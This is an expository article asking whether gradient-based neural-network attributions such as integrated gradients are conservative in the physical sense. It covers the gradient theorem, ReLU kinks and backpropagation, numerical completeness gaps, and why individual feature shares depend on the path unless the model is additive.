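# Do gradient-based attributions for neural networks have a conservative or force-like interpretation?

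## Gradients, line integrals and attributions

Gradient-based attribution methods are used to explain the output of a neural network. Each method uses the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs to compute an attribution, which is a list of numbers, one per input feature, meant to indicate how much each feature contributed. For an image, the features are usually pixels, and the numbers are viewed as a heatmap over the picture. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) motivate such methods with the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A heatmap that is bright on the snow would show this reliance on the background.

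Some of these methods add up the derivatives of a network's output along a path from a reference input to the input being explained. Physicists do the same kind of sum to compute the work a force does on a moving body. If the force is conservative, as gravity is, the work is the same for every route between the same two points. Similarly, the total change in the network's output is the same for every path between the two inputs. However, the division of that total among the features generally depends on the path, so settling on one division requires a further choice.

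### The gradient and the saliency map

A trained network is a function F that takes n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one number, F(x). A classifier returns a score for each of many classes, so F is the score for one chosen class. The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes and the other features stay fixed. The gradient ∇F(x) is the list of all n partial derivatives at x. Backpropagation, the procedure that finds derivatives during training, computes the gradient efficiently, in one backward pass through the network.

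The plain saliency map is a picture of this gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and noted that other researchers had already used a similar technique in Bayesian classification. Their argument starts from a linear model. If the score is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c, the size of wᵢ measures how much pixel i matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near a particular image x₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

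F(x) ≈ F(x₀) + ∇F(x₀) · (x − x₀)

The gradient now takes the place of w. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each component and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. The bright pixels in the resulting map can also be read as those that need to change least to affect the score most.

They expected such pixels to lie on the object, so they used the saliency maps and a colour-segmentation step to draw boxes around objects. On the 2013 ImageNet localisation test the boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry. The network had never trained on object locations, so the gradient evidently carries information about where the object is. But finding the object is a different task from measuring how much each pixel contributed to the score, and the plain gradient has a known defect as a measure of contribution.

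### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the defect with a network that has a single feature:

F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function max(0, ·) is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is common in neural networks. The network's output rises with slope 1 from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, so a saliency map would give the feature a score of 0, even though it is the only feature and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Researchers call this saturation. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, but the score is still 2 × 0 = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues report that saturation in image networks also leaves gradients concentrated on irrelevant features.

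The missing information is in the derivative closer to the starting point. The derivative is 1 between 0 and 1, and 0 between 1 and 2. Multiplying it by the distance over each interval and adding the results gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, which equals the rise in the output. This is ordinary integration for one feature, but with two or more there are many paths from the starting point to the input, and the sum becomes a line integral, which physicists use to compute work.

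### Work, potential and conservative fields

Suppose a 10-kilogram box sits at the foot of a 4-metre ramp up to a platform 2 metres high. Gravity pulls the box down with a force of about 98 newtons. OpenStax's *Work*, a section of a physics textbook, defines the work done over a small displacement as the dot product of force and displacement, so only the part of the force along the motion counts. The work over a whole route is the sum of these small amounts.

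Someone could lift the box straight up and then carry it across to the platform. Gravity does −98 × 2 = −196 joules of work during the lift and none on the level stretch. If they push the box up the ramp instead, only half of gravity's pull, 49 newtons, acts against the motion, but it acts over 4 metres, so the work is again −196 joules. Gravity does +196 joules on the way back down by either route, so its total work over a round trip is zero.

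The work done by friction, by contrast, depends on the path. If the friction force on the box is 20 newtons, friction does −80 joules of work on the way up and another −80 on the way down, and it would do more negative work on a longer ramp. *Conservative and Non-Conservative Forces*, a textbook chapter on a University of Central Florida site, calls a force conservative if its work is the same along every path between two points or, equivalently, if its work around every closed path is zero, and non-conservative otherwise.

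In general notation, a vector field G attaches a list of n numbers G(x) to every point x. A path γ(t) runs from one point to another as t goes from 0 to 1, and γᵢ′(t) is the rate at which its i-th coordinate changes. The line integral of G along γ is

∫ G · dr = ∫₀¹ [ G₁(γ(t)) γ₁′(t) + … + Gₙ(γ(t)) γₙ′(t) ] dt

A conservative field is a field that is the gradient of some scalar function, and that function is its potential. The line integral around a closed loop is the circulation of the field. What ties these definitions to the box on the ramp is the gradient theorem, also known as the fundamental theorem for line integrals. If F has continuous partial derivatives and γ is a piecewise smooth path from b to x, then

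∫ ∇F · dr = F(x) − F(b)

Strang and Herman prove this in *Conservative Vector Fields* for two or three variables, and the same proof works for any number. By the chain rule, the expression under the integral is the derivative of F(γ(t)) with respect to t. Integrating that derivative from t = 0 to t = 1 gives F(x) − F(b), which is the same for every path from b to x. A closed loop starts and ends at the same point, so its circulation is zero.

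Conversely, if a continuous field on an open, connected region has path-independent line integrals, then it is the gradient of a potential F, where F(x) is the line integral of the field from a fixed starting point to x. Path independence ensures that F(x) has only one value at each x.

Nobody can check every path, so in practice people use a test that needs only derivatives. If G is the gradient of a function F with continuous second derivatives, then ∂Gᵢ/∂xⱼ and ∂Gⱼ/∂xᵢ must be equal, because both are the mixed partial derivative ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. UCF's example of a force that fails the test has components 5y and 10x. The derivative of the first component with respect to y is 5 and that of the second with respect to x is 10, so the force has no potential. Calculating the work from (0,0) to (1,1) confirms this, since the force does 10 joules of work if the path goes along x first and then y, but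 5 joules if it goes along y first. Changing the 5 to a 10 makes the two derivatives equal. The force is then the gradient of 10xy, and both routes give 10 joules.

Passing the test guarantees a potential only if the region has no holes, meaning that any loop inside the region can shrink to a point without leaving it. Strang and Herman give the example of the field with components y/(x² + y²) and −x/(x² + y²), which passes the test everywhere except at the origin, where it is undefined and its region therefore has a hole. Its line integral from (1,0) to (−1,0) is −π along the upper half of the unit circle and +π along the lower half, so the field has no potential. A network's inputs normally range over all of n-dimensional space or a box of permitted pixel values. Neither has a hole, so a smooth field on such inputs has a potential exactly when it passes the test.

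One difference from physics is the sign. According to University of Texas lecture notes, a particle in a conservative force field "experiences a force that is equal to minus the gradient ...". The force therefore points towards lower potential energy, which is why things fall. The gradient of a network's output, ∇F, points towards higher output. To treat ∇F as a physical force, one has to define the potential energy as −F, so that the force pushes an input towards a higher score. The mathematical convention omits the minus sign, so the potential of ∇F is F.

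The zero point of potential energy is arbitrary because, according to OpenStax's *Summary*, only differences in potential energy have physical meaning. Similarly, adding a constant to a network's output changes neither its gradient nor the gradient's line integrals.

The gradient of any smooth function is conservative, so a smooth network has a conservative gradient whether its weights are trained or random. This property alone is therefore no evidence that an explanation is good.

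### Path attributions and integrated gradients

Applying the gradient theorem to an explanation requires a starting point. This is the baseline b, the input against which we measure the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by the way people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents its absence. They suggest a black image for vision networks, and for text an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word) of all zeros. They also advise checking that F(b) is close to zero, in which case the total, F(x) − F(b), is nearly equal to the score F(x).

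A path attribution follows a path γ from the baseline to the input and keeps the n terms of the line integral apart instead of adding them together. The share of feature i is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) γᵢ′(t) dt

The shares sum to the full line integral of ∇F, which equals the total by the gradient theorem. This equality between the sum of the shares and the total is called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives it in the same way for the straight path.

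Wang and colleagues note that some researchers call completeness itself "conservative", but this is a different sense of the word. A conservative field is one that has a potential, whereas completeness concerns the sum of one list of numbers, which need not come from a field. For example, a rule that gave the entire total to the first pixel and zero to all the others would be complete. More generally, Wang and colleagues point out that completeness is one equation with as many unknowns as features, so infinitely many lists satisfy it.

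Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, is the path attribution along the straight line γ(t) = b + t(x − b). Each feature then changes at the constant rate xᵢ − bᵢ, which comes out of the integral:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt

The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature has moved. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues say this takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. The method fixes the problem in the saturated example, where the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 1/2 and the feature has moved by 2, so its share is 1.

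The simplest case in which two features share credit is F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1). The gradient is (x₂, x₁), so both partial derivatives equal t at the point (t, t) on the straight line from baseline to input. Integrating t from 0 to 1 gives each feature an attribution of 1/2. The attributions add up to 1, which equals F(1,1) − F(0,0). The plain gradient at (1,1) is (1, 1), which adds up to 2, twice the change in F.

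Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through this example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and then move the baseline to (1,0). The model, the input and the total stay the same, but the first feature no longer changes on the way to (1,1), so its share is 0 and the second feature's share is 1. They argue that both answers are correct because they compare the input with different starting points, one with both features absent and one with only the second absent.

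Two variations on the formula from 2026 help to show which parts of it matter. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) restates a version that multiplies the derivatives by a weight g(t), so that some parts of the line count more than others. The weight g(t) = 2t, for example, favours the part near the input. In the product example, each share then becomes the integral of 2t × t, which is 2/3, and the shares add up to 4/3 although the output rose by only 1. Such weighting generally breaks completeness because the sum is no longer the line integral of ∇F.

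*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) instead cuts the path into small steps, measures the change in output at each step, and divides that change among the features using weights that add up to 1. Completeness then holds whatever the weights are. Integrated gradients roughly correspond to weights proportional to the partial derivatives, and another method, Important Direction Gradient Integration, to weights proportional to their squares. If two features have derivatives of 3 and 1 at a step, the first weighting divides the change 75 to 25 and the second divides it 90 to 10. The gradient theorem gives no basis for choosing between them, because it fixes only the total to be divided.

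### Three questions about path independence

Whether gradient-based attributions are conservative is a separate question for their total, for a single feature's share, and for the scores as a field over all possible inputs.

For a smooth F, integrating the gradient along any path from b to x gives F(x) − F(b), by the gradient theorem, so the total does not depend on the path. The standard version of the theorem assumes continuous partial derivatives. It therefore does not cover the many networks that contain ReLUs, because a ReLU has no derivative at zero.

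Each feature's share generally depends on the path. The share of feature i is the line integral of a field whose i-th component is ∂F/∂xᵢ and whose other components are all zero. These n fields add up to ∇F, which has a potential, but the individual fields generally do not. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) shows that for x₁x₂, a path that first circles the edge of the unit square changes both shares while the total stays at 1.

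With the method and baseline fixed, each input x has its own list of scores, and these lists form a new vector field on the input space. This field may or may not be the gradient of some function. If the scores are the signed partial derivatives, the field is ∇F and its potential is F. The answer is less obvious for integrated gradients. With F = x₁x₂ and a baseline at the origin, the scores at (x₁, x₂) are (x₁x₂/2, x₁x₂/2). They have a potential only if they pass the mixed-partial test, which requires the first score to change with x₂ at the same rate as the second changes with x₁. Completeness does not settle this, because it constrains only the sum of the scores at each input.

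## The total does not depend on the path, even in networks with kinks

The textbook gradient theorem assumes continuous partial derivatives, which some current networks have. Four of the image networks tested in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (ViT-Base, DeiT3, EVA-02 and EfficientNet) use smooth activation functions, so the theorem applies to them directly. ResNet101 uses ReLUs, which make its output piecewise linear. Its gradient is constant on each linear piece and jumps at the boundaries, where the output has kinks. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each group, also produces kinks.

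To cover such networks, Sundararajan and colleagues stated completeness for functions that are continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. "Almost everywhere" means everywhere except on a set of measure zero, such as a set with no length on a line or no area in a plane. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, object that these conditions are too weak. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, which rises continuously from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. It is flat at height 1/2 on the middle third of the interval, flat at 1/4 and 3/4 on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on. The lengths of the flat stretches add up to 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + … = 1, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The integral of the derivative is therefore 0, although the function rises by 1.

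A ReLU network cannot compute Cantor's staircase, because a finite network has only finitely many linear pieces. The objection is therefore to the proof, which must also use a property that networks have and the staircase lacks.

### The gradient theorem for Lipschitz functions

That property is Lipschitz continuity. A function F is Lipschitz if there is a constant K such that, for all inputs x and y,

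|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖

A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant K, its output never changes by more than K times the distance the input moves. A ReLU is Lipschitz with K = 1, and so is taking a maximum. A layer of weighted sums is Lipschitz with a K that depends on its weights, and a chain of Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz. The staircase is not Lipschitz, because it climbs 1/2ⁿ over some intervals of width 1/3ⁿ, and the ratio (3/2)ⁿ grows without limit.

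By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere in its input space. This is still not enough for a line integral, because a path in the plane has no area and can lie entirely among the exceptions. The function max(x, y), for example, is differentiable everywhere except on the line x = y, but a path along that line meets no point where it is differentiable. Lerma and Lucas therefore add a condition on the path. Suppose F is Lipschitz on an open region, γ is a smooth path in that region from b to x, and F is differentiable at γ(t) for almost every t between 0 and 1. Then

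∫ ∇F · dr = F(x) − F(b)

The proof follows the output along the path, g(t) = F(γ(t)), which is a function of one variable.

1. The velocity γ′(t) is continuous on a closed interval, so its size never exceeds some number M. The distance between γ(s) and γ(t) is then at most M|s − t|.
2. Since F is Lipschitz, |g(s) − g(t)| ≤ KM|s − t|, so g is Lipschitz too.
3. A Lipschitz function of one variable is absolutely continuous: its total change over a collection of intervals is as small as required once their combined length is small enough. The fundamental theorem of calculus holds for absolutely continuous functions, so g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(t) dt. The staircase fails at this step because it does all its climbing on a set of length zero.
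4. Wherever F is differentiable at γ(t), the chain rule gives g′(t) = ∇F(γ(t)) · γ′(t). The exceptional values of t have total length zero and do not affect the integral. Substituting this expression for g′(t) in step 3 proves the theorem.

A path that crosses finitely many kinks meets the condition. For example, in the saturated network 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the path from 0 to 2 is at the kink for a single instant.

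The condition can fail when a path runs along a kink, even with ordinary images. This happens, for example, when a photograph has a black border, the baseline is black, and the network's first layer slides small filters over the image without adding a constant. Where a filter covers only the border, its output is exactly zero, the point where a ReLU has its kink, along the whole straight line from baseline to photograph. Covering such cases requires checking what the software computes at the kink.

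### What backpropagation returns at a kink

Software has to use some number for the derivative of a ReLU at 0. Convex analysis allows any value from 0 to 1, and according to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021), the widely used libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow use 0. Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, show the effect on

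f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

This function equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. Let s be the value the software uses for the ReLU derivative at 0. At x = 0 the first term contributes s, and so does the second, because its two minus signs cancel. Backpropagation therefore returns 2s, which is 0 in both libraries.

Setting s to 1/2 would correct this example but not others. The function max(0, max(0, x)) − max(0, −x) also equals x, but its computed derivative at 0 is s² + s, which equals 1 only if s is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. So no single value of s works for every program.

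The integral is still correct. Between x = −1 and x = 1, the computed derivative of f is 1 everywhere except at 0, and a single point does not affect the integral. The integral is therefore 2, which is also the change in f.

Bolte and Pauwels (2020) explain in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* that the wrong derivative arises because automatic differentiation, which includes backpropagation, works on programs. Two programs that compute the same function can give different derivatives at a kink. Implementation invariance requires equivalent networks to receive equal attributions, and gradients satisfy it only where the mathematical gradient exists.

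Kinks can matter even though the output of a ReLU network is differentiable almost everywhere. The chain rule also needs derivatives at the intermediate steps, and an inner layer can map a whole region of inputs to a kink in the next layer. In *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (2020), Bolte and Pauwels tested how often this happens in simple ReLU networks with random weights and a fixed input. For some widths and depths, a ReLU received exactly 0 with a clearly non-zero probability. These networks had no bias terms, so once every unit in one layer outputs 0, every later ReLU receives 0 as well.

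### Conservative set-valued fields

The same paper deals with kinks by allowing a field to have several values at one point. A set-valued field D attaches to each point x a set D(x) of vectors. The sets must be non-empty, closed and bounded, and if vectors from nearby points approach a limit, D must contain that limit at the limiting point. The field is conservative if, for every closed loop γ,

∫₀¹ max { v · γ′(t) : v in D(γ(t)) } dt = 0

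So the circulation is zero even when the vector chosen at each instant is the one that contributes most. Reversing the loop turns the maximum into a minimum, so the integral of the minimum is also zero. Since the maximum is never below the minimum and their integrals are equal, the two must be equal at almost every instant (the exceptions do not affect the integral). At those instants, the vectors in D(γ(t)) can differ only in directions perpendicular to the path.

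As with an ordinary field, if the circulation is zero, line integrals don't depend on the path and the field has a potential. Bolte and Pauwels call a function path differentiable if it is the potential of such a field.

In the example max(0, x) − max(0, −x), allowing every slope from 0 to 1 at each ReLU's kink gives D(0) = [0, 2] and D(x) = {1} elsewhere. The set at 0 contains both the true derivative, 1, and the value the libraries return, 0. A path adds nothing to the total while it rests at 0, because it isn't moving, and a path that passes through 0 spends no time there. The field is therefore conservative, with potential x.

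The potential does not determine the field at every point. For example, one conservative field for a constant function has the values −1, 0 and 1 at x = 0, every value from 0 to 2 at x = 1, and only 0 elsewhere.

Bolte and Pauwels use an equivalent definition, based on the chain rule, to show that backpropagation produces a conservative field. D is a conservative field for F if, along every absolutely continuous path γ, at almost every t, F(γ(t)) changes at the rate v · γ′(t) for every v in D(γ(t)).

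Consider a layer F₁ followed by a layer F₂, and let J₁ and J₂ be the matrices of derivatives that the software uses for them. As the input moves along γ, the first layer's output moves along its own path at the rate J₁γ′(t), so the second layer's output changes at the rate J₂J₁γ′(t). The product J₂J₁ therefore obeys the same chain rule at almost every t, even if neither layer is differentiable on the path. Backpropagation computes this product, so repeating the argument layer by layer covers the whole network.

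Each building block must be path differentiable. The usual network components are, although most Lipschitz functions, in a technical sense, are not. Bolte and Pauwels show that the property holds for every Lipschitz function whose graph can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, including ReLUs and maxima. It also holds for a wider class of "tame" functions that includes the sigmoid and other standard activations. Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning*, argue that tameness is a natural assumption in deep learning.

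For the straight line from baseline to input, the result is

F(x) − F(b) = ∫₀¹ v(t) · (x − b) dt

where v(t) is the vector that backpropagation returns at b + t(x − b). The total is therefore correct even if the line runs along a kink for its whole length, and the same holds for any other absolutely continuous path between the two points.

### A fixed total with undefined shares

The individual shares have no such guarantee. For max(x, y) on the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1), they depend on how the programmer wrote the function. At a point (t, t), increasing x raises the output at rate 1, while decreasing x leaves it unchanged, so the partial derivative for x does not exist. The same is true for y. Software still returns numbers for both. With the ReLU derivative at 0 set to 0, three equivalent programs give the following results.

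| Program for max(x, y) | Share of x | Share of y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| y + max(0, x − y) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x + max(0, y − x) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (x + y)/2 + max(0, (x − y)/2) + max(0, (y − x)/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the first program, x − y is 0 all along the diagonal, so the ReLU contributes no derivative and only the separate y term does. The second program is the same with x and y swapped. The third comes from PyTorch code in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024). That paper also takes two programs that compute the maximum of four numbers and subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but PyTorch can return a non-zero derivative for it.

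At each point where x = y, a conservative set-valued field for max(x, y) contains every vector (a, 1 − a) with a between 0 and 1. The path moves along this line in the direction (1, 1), and the dot product of (a, 1 − a) with (1, 1) is 1 for every a. The total is therefore fixed, but the share of x is a, which the function does not determine. This ambiguity is separate from how shares depend on the path, because here the path, baseline and function are the same and only the code differs.

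The shares are well defined when the input is off the diagonal, but they change abruptly across it. For the input (1, 0.99), x is larger than y at every point on the straight line after the baseline, so x receives the entire total of 1. For (0.99, 1), y receives all of it.

Another remedy is to smooth the function. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* extends its results to ReLU networks by replacing the output at each point with a weighted average over a small neighbourhood. The smoothed network has derivatives of every order, so the textbook theorem applies. For max(x, y) on the diagonal, weights that treat x and y alike give each feature 1/2. This division is reasonable, but it comes from the choice of weights, since max(x, y) itself does not determine a division there.

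### Models with jumps

A decision tree splits input space into boxes by comparing features with thresholds, and returns a constant in each box. Its gradient is zero inside every box and does not exist on the boundaries, so integrating it along a path gives 0 even when the output changes. Conservative set-valued fields do not solve this problem, because their potentials are always continuous.

*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) extends integrated gradients to such models. It replaces the jump with increasingly steep continuous ramps, computes the shares for each ramp, and takes their limit. If the path crosses a threshold on one feature, that feature receives the whole jump.

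A path may also hit a corner where thresholds on several features meet. According to *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020), the method then averages the credit over every order in which the features could cross their thresholds. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff.

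Suppose a tree returns 1 if x and y are both above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. On the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1), x and y cross their thresholds together at (1/2, 1/2). If x crossed first, the output would change only when y crossed, so y would get the credit, and vice versa. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 1/2. For the input (1, 0.9), x crosses before y, so y gets all the credit.

The shares add up to the total in both cases, because the method counts every change in output along the line. The gradient theorem alone is no longer enough to prove completeness, and the credit at a corner depends on an additional averaging rule. The method also requires each boundary to be perpendicular to a feature axis, as in an ordinary decision tree.

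### Numerical error and the completeness gap

Even for a smooth network, the sum that approximates the integral has an error of its own. With m evenly spaced points, the approximation is

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1, …, m

For the saturated network with baseline 0, input 2 and m = 5, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where the derivatives are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The computed share is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8, but the total is 1. The completeness gap, which is the sum of the computed shares minus the total, is therefore −0.2. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this gap and increasing m if the gap is too large. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which they attribute to its strong nonlinearity.

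The gap can be zero even when the shares are wrong. Summing the formula over all features gives a numerical estimate of the total, and the gap measures only the error in that estimate. Consider F(x, y) = min(x, 1/2) + max(0, y − 1/2) on the line from (0,0) to (1,1). Its gradient is (1, 0) on the first half of the line and (0, 1) on the second, so the correct shares are 1/2 each. With five steps, the formula gives 0.4 and 0.6 instead. The errors cancel, so the shares still add up to 1 and the gap is zero.

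Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the problem on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images. Their method finds every point at which the line enters a new linear piece of a ReLU network. The gradient is constant between those points, so each feature's exact share is the sum, over all segments, of its gradient times its change. They compared these exact shares with approximate ones whose step count was chosen using the completeness check, and found mean relative errors of about 25%, 24% and 45%. A small completeness gap is therefore weak evidence that the shares are accurate.

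The exact method needed an average of about 2,600 to 14,100 segments per image, depending on the network. Sums came within 5% of the exact shares with an average of about 137 to 269 points, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, needed about 92 to 223. It was less accurate on some images, so Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend first using the exact method on a test set to find how many points a given network needs.

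Where the points lie also matters. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate error bound for a sum that uses the gradient at the start of each step. Each step adds to the bound half the rate at which the gradient is changing, multiplied by the square of the step's length. The paper chooses the points to minimize this bound. The derivation assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, but in a ReLU network the error comes from the steps that contain a kink. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) smooths the kinks by replacing ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it, and proves for a one-layer network that more smoothing tightens the error bound.

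A short sum can also be exact if the network is designed for it. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules. It replaces ReLUs with the polynomial z + θz², where θ is a learned number. Each block that uses this polynomial at most doubles the degree of the output, so after L blocks the gradient along the line is a polynomial of degree at most 2ᴸ − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a weighted sum at specially chosen points, integrates such a polynomial exactly with 2ᴸ⁻¹ points. With three blocks, four gradient evaluations give both the shares and the total exactly, apart from rounding.

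## Each feature's share depends on the path

For most models, the division of the total among the features changes with the path. For the product F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the two shares along a path from (0,0) to (1,1) are

A₁ = ∫ x₂ dx₁ and A₂ = ∫ x₁ dx₂

Lerma and Lucas note that when the path is plotted in the unit square, with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, A₁ is the area below the path and A₂ is the area above it. The two areas fill the square, so they add up to 1, but bending the path upwards increases A₁ and decreases A₂, which shifts credit from x₂ to x₁.

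| Path from (0,0) to (1,1) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The curve x₂ = x₁² | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| n clockwise laps of the square, then the straight line | 1/2 + n | 1/2 − n | 1 |

In the first row, x₁ grows while x₂ is still 0, so the output stays at 0. The output rises only when x₂ grows, so x₂ gets all the credit.

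The last row comes from *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. Each lap goes up the left side of the square, along the top, down the right side and back along the bottom. Feature 1 gains 1 on the top edge, where x₂ = 1, and loses nothing on the bottom edge, where x₂ = 0. Feature 2 loses 1 on the right side. After ten laps the shares are 10.5 and −9.5, which still add up to 1.

A monotone path, on which each feature moves only towards its final value, cannot include such laps. Both shares of the product then lie between 0 and 1, but every split in that range is still possible. On other paths, even a feature that ends where it started can receive credit. The same paper takes (0,0) as the baseline and (1,0) as the input, and goes from one to the other through (0,1) and (1,1). The share of x₁ is then 1 and that of x₂ is −1, although x₂ and the output are both 0 at each end of the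 path.

### The curl of a single share

The share of feature 1 is the line integral of a field with one non-zero component:

G = (∂F/∂x₁, 0, …, 0)

Ward and colleagues use the curl of this field to find out when the path matters. The curl of a field in three dimensions measures its circulation around very small loops, and has the components

curl G = (∂G₃/∂x₂ − ∂G₂/∂x₃, ∂G₁/∂x₃ − ∂G₃/∂x₁, ∂G₂/∂x₁ − ∂G₁/∂x₂)

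Here G₂ and G₃ are zero and G₁ is ∂F/∂x₁, so

curl G = (0, ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₃, −∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂)

The curl therefore contains only mixed partial derivatives involving feature 1. The field for feature 2, (0, ∂F/∂x₂, 0), has +∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ as the last component of its curl, which cancels the matching term for feature 1 when the fields are added. The other terms cancel in pairs the same way, so the whole gradient has no curl. A single feature's share has only one term from each pair, so its terms don't cancel.

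By Stokes's theorem, the circulation of a field around a loop equals the integral of its curl over any surface whose edge is the loop. Going out along one path and back along another makes a loop, so the difference between a feature's shares on the two paths is the integral of the curl over a surface between them.

With two features this gives a simple rule. If one path lies above the other,

A₁(upper path) − A₁(lower path) = ∬ ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ dx₁ dx₂

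where the integral covers the area between them. The rule also follows directly from ordinary calculus if x₁ increases along both paths. At a given x₁, let the lower path have height l and the upper path height u. The integrands for A₁ then differ by

∂F/∂x₁(x₁, u) − ∂F/∂x₁(x₁, l) = ∫ₗᵘ ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ dx₂

Integrating both sides over x₁ gives the rule. The total is fixed, so feature 2's share changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

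The mixed partial of x₁x₂ is 1 everywhere, so the difference is the area between the paths. This also explains the laps, since each one encloses an area of 1. For other functions, some parts of the square count more than others. For example, the mixed partial of x₁x₂² is 2x₂, so moving the path changes the shares more near the top of the square than near the bottom.

*A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (Cheng, 2026) gives the formula for any number of features. The difference in feature i's share between two paths is a sum over the other features j. Each term integrates ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ over a surface between the paths, weighting each small piece of the surface by the signed area it covers in the plane of xᵢ and xⱼ.

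### Only additive models have path-independent shares

Cheng studies systems that rank items by a score, such as recommender systems. The order of two items depends only on the difference between their scores, and Cheng asks how much of that difference each feature accounts for. This is mathematically the same problem as attribution, with the second item as the baseline.

Cheng's theorem applies to a function F with continuous second derivatives on an open box, where each feature can take any value in its own interval regardless of the others. The following three statements are then equivalent:

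1. Every feature's share is the same along all paths between the same two points.
2. Every mixed partial derivative ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ with i ≠ j is zero throughout the box.
3. F is additive, which means that F(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

To see that the first statement implies the second, suppose some mixed partial involving feature i is not zero at some point. Because it is continuous, it keeps the same sign on a small rectangle around that point. The two routes along the rectangle's edges from one corner to the opposite corner then give feature i different shares, because the shares differ by the integral of the mixed partial over the rectangle, which is not zero.

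If all the mixed partials are zero, each ∂F/∂xᵢ depends only on xᵢ. Let fᵢ be a function of xᵢ with that derivative. Then F − (f₁ + … + fₙ) has zero gradient, so it is a constant c and F is additive.

Finally, if F is additive, the share of feature i is

∫₀¹ fᵢ′(γᵢ(t)) γᵢ′(t) dt = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ)

which depends only on the feature's values at the two ends. In an additive model each share thus has a potential of its own, fᵢ.

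The middle step of the argument relies on the domain being a box. In a C-shaped region, for example, a function F can have zero mixed partials but vary with x₁ only in the upper arm and not in the lower one. Its derivative with respect to x₁ therefore doesn't depend on x₁ alone, so F is not additive.

The theorem also has a single-feature version, in which the share of feature i is path-independent exactly when i does not interact with any other feature, even if the others interact with each other. In x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the share of x₁ always equals the change in x₁, but the shares of x₂ and x₃ depend on the path.

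Additivity is a demanding condition for a neural network. In an additive image classifier, changing one pixel would have the same effect on the score whatever the other pixels were. Such a model could not recognise an edge, because an edge is a relation between neighbouring pixels.

Second derivatives can't be used to tell whether a ReLU network's attributions depend on the path. Every mixed partial is zero on each linear piece, but the network is usually not additive because its features interact at the kinks. For example, max(x, y) has zero mixed partials everywhere except on the diagonal. Yet if x and y change one at a time from (0,0) to (1,1), whichever changes first gets credit for the whole increase.

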